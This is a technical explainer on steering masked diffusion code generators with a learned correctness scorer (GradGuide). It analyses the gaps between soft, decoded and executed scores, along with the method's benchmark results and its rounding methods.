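# Over-optimising a learned correctness scorer: how a steered token distribution can pass while the decoded program fails

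## Steering a program generator with a predicted score

A code-generating language model writes a program as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols, words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Training on existing code teaches the model which tokens tend to occur together, but code that looks plausible can still crash or return the wrong answer. One remedy is to finish a program, run it against tests, and try again if it fails. Steering instead changes the model's output while the model is still writing the program, and requires no retraining.

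Steering requires a signal of whether an unfinished program is on its way to being correct. Some methods get this signal from a scorer, a second neural network that reads a programming problem and a candidate program and predicts how correct the program is without running it. For example, a scorer might output 0.9 for a sorting function, predicting that it will pass about 90% of its tests. Because the scorer is differentiable, its gradient shows how to change each of the generator's token probabilities to raise the prediction. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) introduced GradGuide, which works this way. However, the computer eventually runs one discrete program, so a high prediction for a set of probabilities doesn't guarantee that the program will pass its tests.

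### Why test results give no gradient

A gradient lists how fast a function's output changes when each input changes slightly. Gradient methods improve the output by following these slopes in small steps, but a program can change only by whole tokens. For example, a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n might use the condition `i <= n`. If the generator writes `i < n` instead, the loop stops one number early. On tests with n = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, the correct loop passes all five, while the faulty one passes only n = 0, where the sum is zero either way. No program lies halfway between the two, so there is no slope to follow from one to the other.

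Shao and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must hold exactly, from soft constraints, which give graded feedback before the program meets the requirement. Requiring all five tests to pass is a hard constraint, while rewarding each additional pass is a soft one, under which the faulty loop scores 0.2 instead of 0. The share of passed tests is graded but does not provide a gradient, because it comes from executing a discrete program. Here, changing a single token raises it from 0.2 to 1.0. The method therefore needs a scorer, whose prediction is both graded and differentiable.

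The same substitution appears outside programming. In *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) generated molecules as strings of text and wanted only those that a laboratory could easily synthesise. The standard software for rating ease of synthesis has no gradient, so they trained a network to imitate its ratings and steered generation with that network. They used a separate external model to evaluate the finished molecules.

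### How a masked diffusion language model writes

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with a placeholder, the mask token, in every position and replaces the masks over many steps, in any order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 1, masked each token with that probability, and trained the network to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

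Generation runs this in reverse:

1. The sampler, the procedure that runs the network, fills every position of the answer with the mask token.
2. The network reads the prompt and the partly masked answer, and outputs a token distribution for every masked position at once. A token distribution is the set of probabilities for each possible token at one position.
3. The sampler picks a token for each of those positions, commits the picks in which the network has most confidence, and masks the others again.
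4. The network predicts the remaining positions afresh, now with the committed tokens as context, and the cycle repeats until no masks are left.

Confidence here usually means the probability of the most likely token, as *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains in describing LLaDA's decoding. In theory, the choice of which tokens to mask again should be random, but Nie and colleagues also use the confidence rule, which they took from earlier work. The number of steps trades speed against quality. When moving from time t to an earlier time s, the sampler masks a fraction s/t of its new predictions again. Over four evenly spaced steps, it masks three quarters of them, then two thirds, then half, then none, so an equal share of the answer settles at each step. The decoder in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026), which applies the same loop to an older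 type of masked model, instead uses a cosine curve to set how many positions remain masked.

In the basic procedure, only uncommitted tokens can still change. The order in which the model commits tokens can vary with the task. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Dream-Coder 7B* that their code model sketches the outline first for complex algorithms and works from left to right on simple completions.

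The output of the second step matters most for steering. At every stage, the network provides a soft program, which is a list of token distributions for all positions, including those far from settled. An autoregressive model halfway through a function has a distribution only for the next token. A scorer attached to a diffusion model can score the whole draft, including the return statement, while most of it can still change.

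The code generators in GradGuide's experiments are research models of about 7 billion parameters, well below the strongest coding systems of 2026. Dream-Coder 7B, the best of them under steering, solves 21.4% of LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a different benchmark of real software engineering tasks, and Anthropic has since replaced that model with stronger ones. Diffusion models have also grown. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes one with 25.2 billion parameters, and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* announces a commercial model more than 40 times the size of the company's first.

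### From probabilities to a program

Suppose that at some step the network gives these distributions for the loop condition:

| Position | Token probabilities | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i` 0.90, `j` 0.10 | `i` |
| 2 | `<` 0.55, `<=` 0.45 | `<` |
| 3 | `n` 0.80, `m` 0.20 | `n` |

Argmax decoding takes the most probable token at each position. Here it produces `i < n`, the faulty condition, and discards the 0.45 probability that the network placed on the correct operator. If the sampler committed one token per step, it would commit `i` now and predict the other two tokens again. The operator probabilities might then change once `n` was also committed.

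Both GradGuide and the molecule work rely on this rule. Cardei and colleagues say that their method acts on token probabilities but judges constraints on the decoded sequence, and that the argmax between the two has no useful derivative. In the table, raising the probability of `<=` from 0.45 to 0.46 doesn't change the decoded program, so the test result stays the same and the slope is zero. Raising it past 0.50 increases the number of passed tests from one to five. Because test results are flat except at such jumps, they give a gradient method no slope to follow.

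### What steering moves, and how far

A neural network can score a soft program because it computes with numbers that represent tokens. It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and related tokens tend to have similar lists. With only two numbers per token, `<` might have the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and `<=` the embedding (0.3, 0.8), while `return` might be far from both at (−0.7, 0.1). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network can do the same arithmetic on points between two embeddings, so a scorer can accept a blend of `<` and `<=` even though no compiler could. The scorer's output on such blends is the soft score, and steering follows the gradient of this score.

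A gradient followed without restraint could drag the probabilities anywhere, including toward text that no longer resembles code. Steering methods therefore charge a price for distance from the generator's own prediction, usually measured by KL divergence. For an original distribution x and a steered distribution y over the same tokens v, it is

D(y ‖ x) = Σ y(v) · ln( y(v) / x(v) ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. At each step, Shao and colleagues look for the distribution that minimises this quantity plus a penalty for predicted failure. The measure is not symmetric, and Cardei and colleagues use it the other way round, with the original distribution first.

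A cap on KL divergence limits how far the probabilities move, but it is a poor guide to whether the decoded program changes. In the example, moving the operator's probabilities from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55 gives a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but turns the faulty loop into the correct one. Moving them to 0.95 and 0.05 instead gives 0.41 nats, twenty times as much, and leaves the decoded program unchanged.

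### Two gaps between a predicted pass and a real one

Three numbers describe a steered program. The soft score is the scorer's output on the token distributions. The decoded score is the same scorer's output on the program that argmax decoding produces from them. The execution result comes from compiling and running that program. To put it on the same 0-to-1 scale, count a program that fails to compile as 0 and any other program as the share of tests it passes, which is also how Shao and colleagues labelled the examples for their scorer. Then

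soft score − execution result = (soft score − decoded score) + (decoded score − execution result).

The decoded score cancels on the right, so the equation holds for any scorer and any program. The first bracket is the relaxation gap, the error introduced by decoding probabilities into tokens. The second is the proxy gap, the scorer's error on the decoded program. Shao and colleagues briefly acknowledge the relaxation gap, describing it as "drift" between soft satisfaction and what the decoded program achieves.

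Either gap can occur without the other. In both invented cases below, steering ends with a soft score of 0.90, but the decoded program contains the faulty `i < n` and passes only one test in five.

| | Soft score | Decoded score | Execution result | Relaxation gap | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |

In case A, steering has raised the probability of `<=` to 0.49 and left `<` at 0.51. The scorer gives this blend a high score, but argmax decoding picks `<`. When run on the decoded program, the scorer detects the fault and predicts the test result exactly. In case B, the generator assigns nearly all the probability to `<`, so decoding makes no meaningful difference, and the scorer misses an off-by-one error in a familiar-looking loop. Telling the cases apart requires running the scorer again on the decoded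 program, because the soft score and the test results look the same in both.

The gaps can also have opposite signs. If the soft score is 0.80, the decoded score is 0.50 and the program passes four of five tests, the relaxation gap is 0.30 and the proxy gap is −0.30, so they sum to zero. Agreement between the soft score and the tests is therefore weak evidence that either step is sound.

The relaxation gap also depends on when one measures it. If the sampler treats a committed token as certain, the soft program has fewer uncertain tokens as generation proceeds, and by the last step it is identical to the decoded program. The gap is then zero, however large it was earlier. It does harm at those earlier steps, where the gradient of the soft score influences which tokens the sampler commits.

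Either gap can change during steering. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while true quality falls. Suppose a scorer has correctly learned that programs that check their inputs tend to pass more tests. Gentle steering adds a missing check, and the share of tests passed rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Harder steering adds checks that reject valid inputs, so the predicted score climbs to 0.95 while the share passed drops to 0.4. Research on reward models, the scorers that developers use to train chatbots, has measured how such declines depend on how far a model has moved from its starting point.

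A scorer that is inaccurate from the start can do harm even without prolonged optimisation. Shao and colleagues replaced their trained scorer with the same network as it was before training on execution results. On finished programs for one set of C++ problems, the untrained network's predictions differed from the real result by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the trained scorer. Steering with the untrained network reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 8.5 percentage points on that set and 5.3 points on a second, compared with no steering.

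## How GradGuide turns a pass-or-fail test into a gradient

GradGuide is half of Constrained Diffusion for Code, a framework by Shao and colleagues. It deals with functional correctness, while the other half uses static analysis to repair security flaws. Once the generator has proposed a distribution for every position, GradGuide can change the outcome in two ways, both guided by the same scorer. Proposal correction shifts the probabilities at positions where the sampler hasn't committed a token yet. Remasking replaces committed tokens with the mask token, so that the generator has to predict them again.

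### The scorer and what it reads

The scorer is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, an open code model about a fifth the size of the generators, with LoRA adapters. The adapters are small sets of added weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues trained them on about 59,000 programs from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. They labelled each program with its execution result, so the scorer learns from near misses as well as complete successes.

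During generation, the scorer reads averaged embeddings. If x_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and E(v) is that token's embedding, the input at position i is

e_i = Σ x_i(v) · E(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. In the loop condition from the previous section, `<` has probability 0.55 and embedding (0.2, 0.9), while `<=` has probability 0.45 and embedding (0.3, 0.8). The scorer therefore receives (0.245, 0.855), which belongs to neither operator.

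This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, and so does the scorer's output. By the chain rule, the score's slope with respect to the probability of token v is the dot product of E(v) with the gradient at e_i. If that gradient is (4, −4), the slope is −2.8 for `<` and −2.0 for `<=`. Since probabilities must sum to one, only the difference between the slopes matters, and moving 0.01 of probability from `<` to `<=` raises the predicted score by 0.008.

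GradGuide then turns the score into a violation, which measures how far the prediction falls short of a target τ. Writing s for the scorer,

V(y) = max(0, τ − s(y)).

If τ is 0.9 and the soft score is 0.56, the violation is 0.34. The violation is zero once the score reaches 0.9, so raising a soft program's score beyond the target doesn't reduce it further. Shao and colleagues define one violation for each constraint and add them up, but a single correctness score needs only one.

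### Choosing where to edit

Changing every position at once would disturb parts of the program that are already right. GradGuide therefore gives each position a number for how much it seems to deserve an edit:

a_i = ‖gradient of V at e_i‖ + α_H · H(x_i) + α_C · (1 − largest probability at i).

The gradient's length measures how strongly the predicted violation depends on that position. H is the entropy of the token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The last term is larger when the most probable token has low probability. The weights α_H and α_C set how much the generator's uncertainty counts relative to the scorer's gradient.

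For the loop condition, with both weights set to 1 and invented gradients for `i` and `n`, the calculation gives:

| Most probable token | Gradient length | Entropy | 1 − largest probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| `<` | 5.66 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 6.80 |
| `n` | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

GradGuide takes the k positions with the highest totals and expands each to a coherent piece of code, such as the enclosing expression, line or block. In this example, it would probably make the whole condition editable rather than just the operator. The expansion is meant to protect syntax, because editing an opening bracket can break a program if the closing bracket stays fixed.

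### The corrected distribution

Proposal correction looks for a new soft program y that the scorer rates more highly but that stays close to the generator's proposal x. With a single constraint, it minimises

D(y ‖ x) + λ · V(y) + (μ/2) · V(y)² + β · Σ D(y_i ‖ x_i),

where the final sum covers only positions outside the chosen edit region.

- D(y ‖ x) is the KL divergence of the corrected program from the proposal.
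- λ · V(y) charges a constant price for each unit of predicted violation.
- (μ/2) · V(y)² adds a price that grows with the violation. A large shortfall produces a strong push, which fades as the score approaches τ.
- β · Σ D(y_i ‖ x_i) charges again for changes outside the edit region. Those positions already pay through D(y ‖ x), so a change there costs 1 + β times as much as the same change inside.

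The combination of a linear and a squared penalty is called an augmented Lagrangian. With a squared penalty alone, the optimisation tends to stop short of the target, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero as the violation does. The linear part keeps its full slope up to the threshold, and the algorithm can raise λ until that slope outweighs the penalty for moving away from x.

GradGuide does this minimisation by gradient descent. It represents y as the softmax of a table of unrestricted numbers, one for each token at each position. Softmax turns any numbers into positive values that sum to one, so a gradient step can't produce an invalid probability. The table starts at log(x + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, so y begins almost exactly at the generator's proposal. After a fixed number of steps, the sampler continues with y in place of x.

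Before adjusting the proposal x, GradGuide decodes it by argmax. If the scorer already rates the decoded program at or above a threshold, the sampler skips the adjustment and continues with x unchanged. Shao and colleagues give no values for the thresholds, the number of inner steps or the edit budget, so we don't know how strongly the deployed version changes the proposal at each step.

### Reopening tokens that the sampler has committed

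Correcting a distribution doesn't directly change tokens that the sampler has already chosen. If the sampler chose `<` at step 100, a later correction that favours `<=` won't replace it. Remasking handles this case, but only when three conditions hold: few masks remain, so there is nearly a whole program to evaluate; the program has edits left in its budget; and the decoded program fails a constraint test. GradGuide then masks the chosen region, and the generator refills it with proposal correction on.

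Correction during the refill may matter a good deal, because a generator given the same context tends to repeat its mistake. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where every cell has exactly one right digit. When a single wrong cell was masked and a fine-tuned LLaDA model predicted it again, the wrong digit still had an average probability of 0.869, or 0.962 if the model had committed it sixteen steps earlier. Reopening exactly the wrong cells repaired 6 of 77 failed puzzles, and reopening part of the preceding reasoning as well repaired 13.

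The KL term makes such a confident mistake hard to reverse. If all the remaining probability lies on the right digit, making the two digits equally likely adds 0.39 nats to the KL term when the wrong digit starts at 0.869, and 0.96 nats when it starts at 0.962. Making `<` and `<=` equally likely from 0.55 and 0.45 adds only 0.005. GradGuide's penalty therefore has to outweigh a KL increase roughly 80 to 190 times as large to correct the Sudoku digit. These figures may not carry over to code, because Sudoku cells constrain each other more tightly than most tokens in a program do. But a bug that the surrounding lines support should still be harder to steer away from than an isolated slip.

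### The check on the decoded program

The penalties act on a soft program, while the tests will run on a discrete one. Shao and colleagues respond to this in the rule that sets the multipliers λ and μ. Let d be the program that argmax gives for the proposal x. After each step,

λ becomes λ + μ · V(d),

and μ grows by a fixed factor if V(d) hasn't fallen enough since the previous check. The violation in this rule is that of the decoded program, and the aim is to reduce the relaxation gap.

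The loop condition shows how this can help. Suppose the scorer's output rises evenly from 0.2 when `<` is certain to 1.0 when `<=` is certain. Suppose also that τ is 0.9, λ starts at 0, μ stays at 0.3, the generator makes the same proposal at two successive steps, and the minimisation is exact.

At the first step, correction raises the probability of `<=` only from 0.45 to 0.47, so argmax still gives the faulty `i < n`. The decoded proposal scores 0.2 and its violation is 0.7, which raises λ to 0.21. At the next step, correction with this λ raises `<=` to 0.51, so the decoded condition becomes `i <= n` and the program passes. If the rule had used the soft violation of 0.34 instead of the decoded one, λ would have reached only 0.10, `<=` would have stopped at 0.49, and the program would still have failed.

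The check lags by one step because the program d comes from x, the proposal before correction, and not from y. When correction first puts `<=` ahead, the rule is still applied to `i < n` at that step and raises λ once more. If correction breaks something, the scorer can detect the damage only when it appears in the generator's next proposal. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion for Language, Chemistry, and Code*, the project page for an earlier method by Cardei and colleagues, describes placing the constraint on the argmax of the corrected distribution instead. GradGuide's sampler takes 256 steps for at most 512 tokens, settling about two tokens per step, so a one-step delay is short. However, any correction at the last step goes into the program unchecked.

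A more serious limitation is that raising λ has no effect when the soft program passes but the decoded one fails. λ multiplies V(y), the violation of the soft program. If the soft score has already reached τ, V(y) and its slope are zero around the starting point, so multiplying them by a larger λ still gives zero. The objective is then at its minimum when y equals x, and the probabilities stay where they are. In the previous section's example, a blend with 0.49 on `<=` had a soft score of 0.90 and a decoded score of 0.20. With τ at 0.9, the gate would correctly let correction run and the rule would correctly raise λ, but the correction would leave the probabilities unchanged.

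Taking one threshold throughout, and assuming that the scorer also makes the decision about remasking, the equations give four cases:

| Soft score | Decoded score | Proposal correction | Remasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below τ | Below τ | Runs, and λ rises for the next step | Can start |
| τ or above | Below τ | Runs without a slope, so the higher λ has no effect | Can start, with positions chosen by uncertainty alone |
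| Below τ | τ or above | Doesn't run | Doesn't start |
| τ or above | τ or above | Doesn't run | Doesn't start |

If the soft score later drops below τ, the stored λ in the second row would make correction push harder. Until then, only remasking can act, and it has lost part of its guidance because the formula for choosing positions uses the gradient of the same V, which is now zero everywhere. The remaining signals, entropy and low confidence, are useful when the disagreement comes from a token split 0.51 to 0.49, but they help little with a token that the sampler has already committed and treats as certain.

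The last two rows show what the check can't catch. In both, the scorer passes the decoded program, and the equations don't test whether that pass is correct. If the scorer wrongly passes a familiar loop with an off-by-one error, V(d) is zero, λ doesn't rise, the gate skips correction, and remasking never begins. Decoding before scoring therefore partly addresses the relaxation gap but not the proxy gap, because the same scorer is used on both sides of the comparison.

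Shao and colleagues don't report how often the soft and decoded scores disagree, and they measure the scorer's accuracy only on finished programs, so it is unclear how often the second row occurs. Their ablations don't compare this multiplier rule with one based on the soft score, so it is also unclear how much of GradGuide's success depends on the safeguard.

### How many more programs pass

Shao and colleagues tested GradGuide on two sets of C++ problems: the 164 tasks of HumanEval-X and 397 translated from MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. For each problem, the model received a description and a function signature. In the main comparison, it produced one program per problem at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, and a problem counted as solved only if the program compiled and passed every test. With Dream-Coder 7B, GradGuide raised the share of problems solved,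 known as the pass@1 rate, from 34.1% to 65.2% on HumanEval-X and from 27.7% to 59.2% on MBPP.

The compile rates help to show what kind of errors went away. Converted from percentages to numbers of problems, the results for all three generators are:

| Generator and benchmark | Compile | Pass all tests | Compile but fail a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder 7B, HumanEval-X | 110 → 130 | 56 → 107 | 54 → 23 |
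| DiffuCoder 7B, HumanEval-X | 71 → 82 | 40 → 61 | 31 → 21 |
| Dream 7B, HumanEval-X | 66 → 73 | 17 → 34 | 49 → 39 |
| Dream-Coder 7B, MBPP | 163 → 286 | 110 → 235 | 53 → 51 |
| DiffuCoder 7B, MBPP | 214 → 226 | 112 → 166 | 102 → 60 |
| Dream 7B, MBPP | 241 → 243 | 101 → 134 | 140 → 109 |

In five of the six rows, passes increased by clearly more than compiles, so GradGuide must have removed some logic errors. The exception is Dream-Coder on MBPP, which also had the largest gain in percentage points. In that row, 123 more programs compiled and 125 more passed, while the number that compiled but gave wrong answers barely changed. Individual programs may have moved between groups in either direction, but the totals suggest that GradGuide mostly repaired compile errors. Dream-Coder's starting point was also strangely low. Without steering, its programs compiled on only 41.1% of these problems,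 compared with 60.7% for Dream 7B, even though Dream 7B is the weaker coder on HumanEval-X.

A program can compile and still fail its tests. Shao and colleagues compared GradGuide with a decoder that forces the output to follow the programming language's grammar. On HumanEval-X, this decoder made about 50 more of Dream 7B's programs compile, but only one more pass. GradGuide made 7 more compile and 17 more pass, so the scorer evidently carries some information about what the program is supposed to do.

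Dream-Coder also solved more problems in one steered attempt than it did in ten unsteered attempts (55.5% on HumanEval-X and 54.2% on MBPP). The other two generators did not. Dream 7B solved 51.8% of HumanEval-X in ten unsteered attempts but 20.7% in one steered attempt, so it could often write a correct program when GradGuide failed to steer it to one. Steered Dream-Coder performed about as well as DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, an ordinary left-to-right model of similar size. DeepSeek-Coder solved 64.0% of HumanEval-X and 60.7% of MBPP when it was allowed one retry after feedback on whether its program had passed.

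### What each part contributed

Shao and colleagues also ran the parts of GradGuide separately. On HumanEval-X, proposal correction alone raised the pass rate by 6.1 percentage points (10 problems), and remasking alone raised it by 16.5 points (27 problems). Using both added 51 problems, more than the separate gains combined (37). Editing at random brought no gain, so the benefit doesn't come merely from giving the generator another try.

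The surplus of 14 problems fits the Sudoku finding. Remasking reopens a position where the generator committed a mistake, but the generator is still likely to repeat it. Proposal correction can steer it away from the mistake only once the position is open. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Shao and colleagues don't report how often a reopened region was regenerated unchanged.

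Remasking alone also did better than correction alone. With correction off, the scorer's gradient still chooses which region to reopen, but the generator fills that region from its own probabilities, which are not adjusted to raise the score. Oh and colleagues go further and use no gradient during generation. Their verifier scores a partly finished draft made of actual tokens, and if the score is low, the generator rewrites the latest 32-token block up to four times and keeps the best version. On the original Python version of MBPP, this raised one Dream model from 43.8% to 55.2%, at 2.9 times the computation of plain decoding. This method can still have a proxy gap, but it has no relaxation gap because the verifier never scores a blend of tokens.

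The smaller differences in GradGuide's results need caution because each main pass@1 figure comes from a single deterministic run, with no measure of spread. A separate run that Shao and colleagues used to count tokens gives a rough idea of the variation. It generated 26,723 tokens on HumanEval-X, or 265 per solved problem, which implies about 101 solved problems instead of 107. That difference of six is small compared with the gain of 51 problems, but not compared with the gain of 10 from proposal correction alone, and it is larger than the two-problem lead over DeepSeek-Coder.

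### What the steering costs

On HumanEval-X, GradGuide increased Dream-Coder's average time per program from 4.23 to 7.99 seconds, a factor of 1.89, and its peak memory from 15.1 to 23.1 gigabytes. Dream 7B's average time rose by a factor of 1.72. The extra time was uneven across programs, with half of Dream-Coder's taking 6.1 seconds or less and the slowest 5% taking more than 17 seconds.

One forward and backward pass through the scorer took about 50 milliseconds, so the average extra 3.76 seconds per program allows at most 76 passes. A pass at each of the 256 steps would have taken almost 13 seconds. GradGuide must therefore have left most steps unsteered, which fits its description as adaptive.

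GradGuide's edits were also fairly local. In programs that needed correction, it changed a median of 32 tokens on HumanEval-X and 35 on MBPP, whereas retrying with a left-to-right model rewrote 123 and 98.

### Who decides that a program has failed

GradGuide starts remasking when the decoded program fails to satisfy the constraint. It can test this with an exact check, such as compiling the program or running its unit tests, if one is available. Otherwise, it checks whether the scorer's prediction reaches τ. Shao and colleagues don't say which method they used in the experiments, though the choice affects how to read all these results.

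Whether remasking relied on the benchmark's tests or on the scorer matters because those tests also decide the final grade. If it relied on the tests, the sampler could keep reopening a program until it passed or the budget ran out, and the pass rate would partly measure the benefit of retrying with access to the grading tests. DeepSeek-Coder received the same kind of help, but only once. If remasking relied on the scorer, GradGuide used no test results during generation, and the gains are much better evidence that the scorer helps.

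Two details suggest that the scorer, rather than real tests, decides when to remask a program. First, the reported times include all calls to the scorer and the static analyser, with no mention of compiling or running tests. Second, GradGuide left 34% of DiffuCoder's programs untouched, but only 24.4% pass without steering. If real tests made the decision, every program about to fail would trigger remasking, so the untouched share could not exceed the share that passes unsteered. Some programs apparently failed without triggering remasking, as one would expect from a scorer that sometimes overrates them.

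Neither clue is conclusive. The timing run may have sampled different programs than the run that produced the pass rates, and for Dream-Coder both shares are 34%, which could happen with either judge. If the scorer was the judge, no code was run between the problem description and the finished program.

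## Why token probabilities can satisfy a constraint that the decoded program breaks

GradGuide's correction can stop on a soft program whose decoded version fails, even if the scorer scores every real program correctly. Just two undecided tokens can make the soft and decoded scores disagree almost completely.

### Three scores for one soft program

Suppose a generator has written a function that declares a variable and later returns it. Only the variable's name is still open, in two places:

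| Position | Probability of `x` | Probability of `y` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (declaration) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 (return statement) | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The function compiles only if both names match. An invented scorer checks this by comparing the embeddings at the two positions:

s = 1 − (distance between the two embeddings) / (distance from E(`x`) to E(`y`)).

On real programs, this gives 1 when the names match and 0 when they differ, so the scorer makes no mistakes there. The same soft program nevertheless has three different scores:

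- **Soft score: 0.9.** The scorer reads averaged embeddings. The one at position 1 lies 45% of the way from E(`x`) to E(`y`), and the one at position 2 lies 55% of the way. They are a tenth of the full distance apart.
- **Expected score: 0.495.** This is the average score of programs sampled by drawing each token independently from its own distribution. The pair `x`, `x` has probability 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and so does `y`, `y`. Only these two pairs score 1.
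- **Decoded score: 0.** Argmax picks `x` for the declaration and `y` for the return statement.

With a threshold of 0.8, the violation is zero, so correction stops, and the decoded function returns a variable that it never declared.

The relaxation gap here is 0.9, and the expected score divides it into two parts:

soft score − decoded score = (soft score − expected score) + (expected score − decoded score) = 0.405 + 0.495.

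Averaging the embeddings before scoring them causes the 0.405. Choosing the program by argmax causes the 0.495.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. At 0.95, correction would move the probability of `x` to 0.525 at position 1 and 0.475 at position 2, then stop, and argmax would still decode `x`, `y`. The same can happen at any threshold below 1. The soft score reaches 1 when both positions are split evenly, even though the generator then has no preference for either name.

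### Scoring an average is not averaging the scores

The 0.405 arises because mismatches in opposite directions cancel. Among sampled programs, 30.25% declare `x` and return `y`, while 20.25% do the reverse. Both kinds fail, so in 50.5% of samples the declared and returned names are the full distance apart. But the embedding differences have opposite signs in the two groups, so averaging the embeddings before measuring the distance leaves only 30.25 − 20.25 = 10% of it.

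A function of an average equals the average of the function only in special cases, such as when the function is linear. With a different formula, the soft score here would match the expected score. If `x` has the embedding (1, 0), `y` has the embedding (0, 1), and the score is the dot product of the embeddings at the two positions, real programs still score 1 or 0, but the averaged embeddings now score 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. Two scorers can therefore agree on every runnable program and still give very different soft scores, so testing them on finished programs won't reveal the difference.

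Real language models are not linear in this sense either. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, fed blended embeddings to four diffusion models and compared the predictions with two references. One was the plain average of the model's predictions for each possible discrete input, which corresponds to an expected score. The other averaged the logarithms of those predictions, so an output stays unlikely if any heavily weighted input makes it nearly impossible. All four models' predictions were closer to the logarithmic average. Dream's diverged by 0.012 from the logarithmic average and by 0.057 from the plain one. The models were generators rather than scorers, the prompts had only two to four masked positions, and the blends included the mask token's embedding. Still, the result is direct evidence that a network's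 output on a blend can differ from its average output on the tokens in the blend.

### Separate distributions cannot record that two tokens must agree

The expected score has a weakness of its own, because it assumes that the tokens are drawn independently. A soft program lists one distribution per position and contains nothing about which tokens go together. Very different beliefs about the whole function can produce the same list:

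| Declared, returned | Independent | Mostly matching | Never matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x`, `x` | 0.2475 | 0.45 | 0 |
| `x`, `y` | 0.3025 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| `y`, `x` | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.45 |
| `y`, `y` | 0.2475 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Share that compiles | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0 |

In every column, the declaration is `x` with probability 0.55 and the return statement uses `x` with probability 0.45. The soft program is therefore the same in all three cases, so even a perfect scorer that takes it as input would give the same score whether 90% of the intended programs compile or none do.

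The soft score of 0.9 equals the share in the "mostly matching" column because, for this scorer and two candidate names, the soft score is always the highest rate of agreement that the two distributions allow. It would accurately predict the rate of agreement if something coordinated the two choices, but argmax makes each choice separately.

Kawamura and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". When a diffusion model predicted both words at once, the most likely pair was "Harry Wars". They point out that better predictions for each position can't remove this error, because multiplying the single-position distributions together generally gives the wrong distribution over pairs, even when each one is exactly right.

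### Rounding one position at a time

The expected score does have a useful property that the soft score lacks. For a soft program p, it is

F(p) = Σ s(X) · p₁(X₁) · p₂(X₂) · … · p_L(X_L),

where the sum runs over all programs X of L tokens. Grouping the terms by the token v at position i gives

F(p) = Σ p_i(v) · F_i(v),

where F_i(v) is the expected score after fixing position i to v and leaving the other distributions as they are. F_i(v) doesn't depend on the probabilities at position i, so F is linear in them. It is a weighted average of the values F_i(v), and the largest value in a set is never below the set's weighted average. Fixing position i to the token with the largest F_i(v) therefore can't lower the expected score. After repeating this for every position, only one program is left, and its score is at least the expected score at the start.

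In the example, this takes two steps:

1. At position 1, choosing `x` gives an expected score of 0.45, because the return statement matches with probability 0.45. Choosing `y` gives 0.55. The procedure picks `y`, and the expected score rises from 0.495 to 0.55.
2. At position 2, `x` now scores 0 and `y` scores 1. The procedure picks `y`.

The result is `y`, `y`, which scores 1. Starting with position 2 instead gives `x`, `x`, which also scores 1.

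Argmax has no such guarantee because it chooses each token by its probability p_i(v), without using F_i(v). Fixing position 1 to `x` lowers the expected score to 0.45, and then fixing position 2 to `y` lowers it to 0. If the tokens are independent, argmax returns the most probable program, but that program can still be rare. With twenty positions whose top tokens each have probability 0.55, its probability is about six in a million. If a scorer gives that program 0 and every other program 1, the expected score is above 0.9999 even though the decoded program scores 0.

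Computer scientists call the one-at-a-time procedure the method of conditional probabilities. Joel Spencer and Prabhakar Raghavan described it in the late 1980s as a way to turn a proof that a good solution exists into an algorithm that finds one. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, applied it to the output of a neural network. Their network gives each node of a graph a probability of belonging to the solution, such as the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other. The decoder goes through the nodes from most to least probable and includes or excludes each according to the conditional expectation.

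*Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (Bu, Jo and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger version. At each step, its method evaluates every value at every position and fixes the choice with the best expected score. The final solution is no worse than the soft one, and no change to a single position can improve it. The paper also extends the analysis from yes-or-no choices to choices among several options, which is what tokens require.

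The guarantee is only that the result scores at least as well as the starting point, so rounding can still miss the best program. Suppose `x`, `x` compiles but passes only half the tests, `y`, `y` passes them all, and both positions give `x` a probability of 0.8. The expected score is 0.36. Rounding picks `x` twice and scores 0.5, which satisfies the guarantee. Reaching `y`, `y` from there would require changing both names at once.

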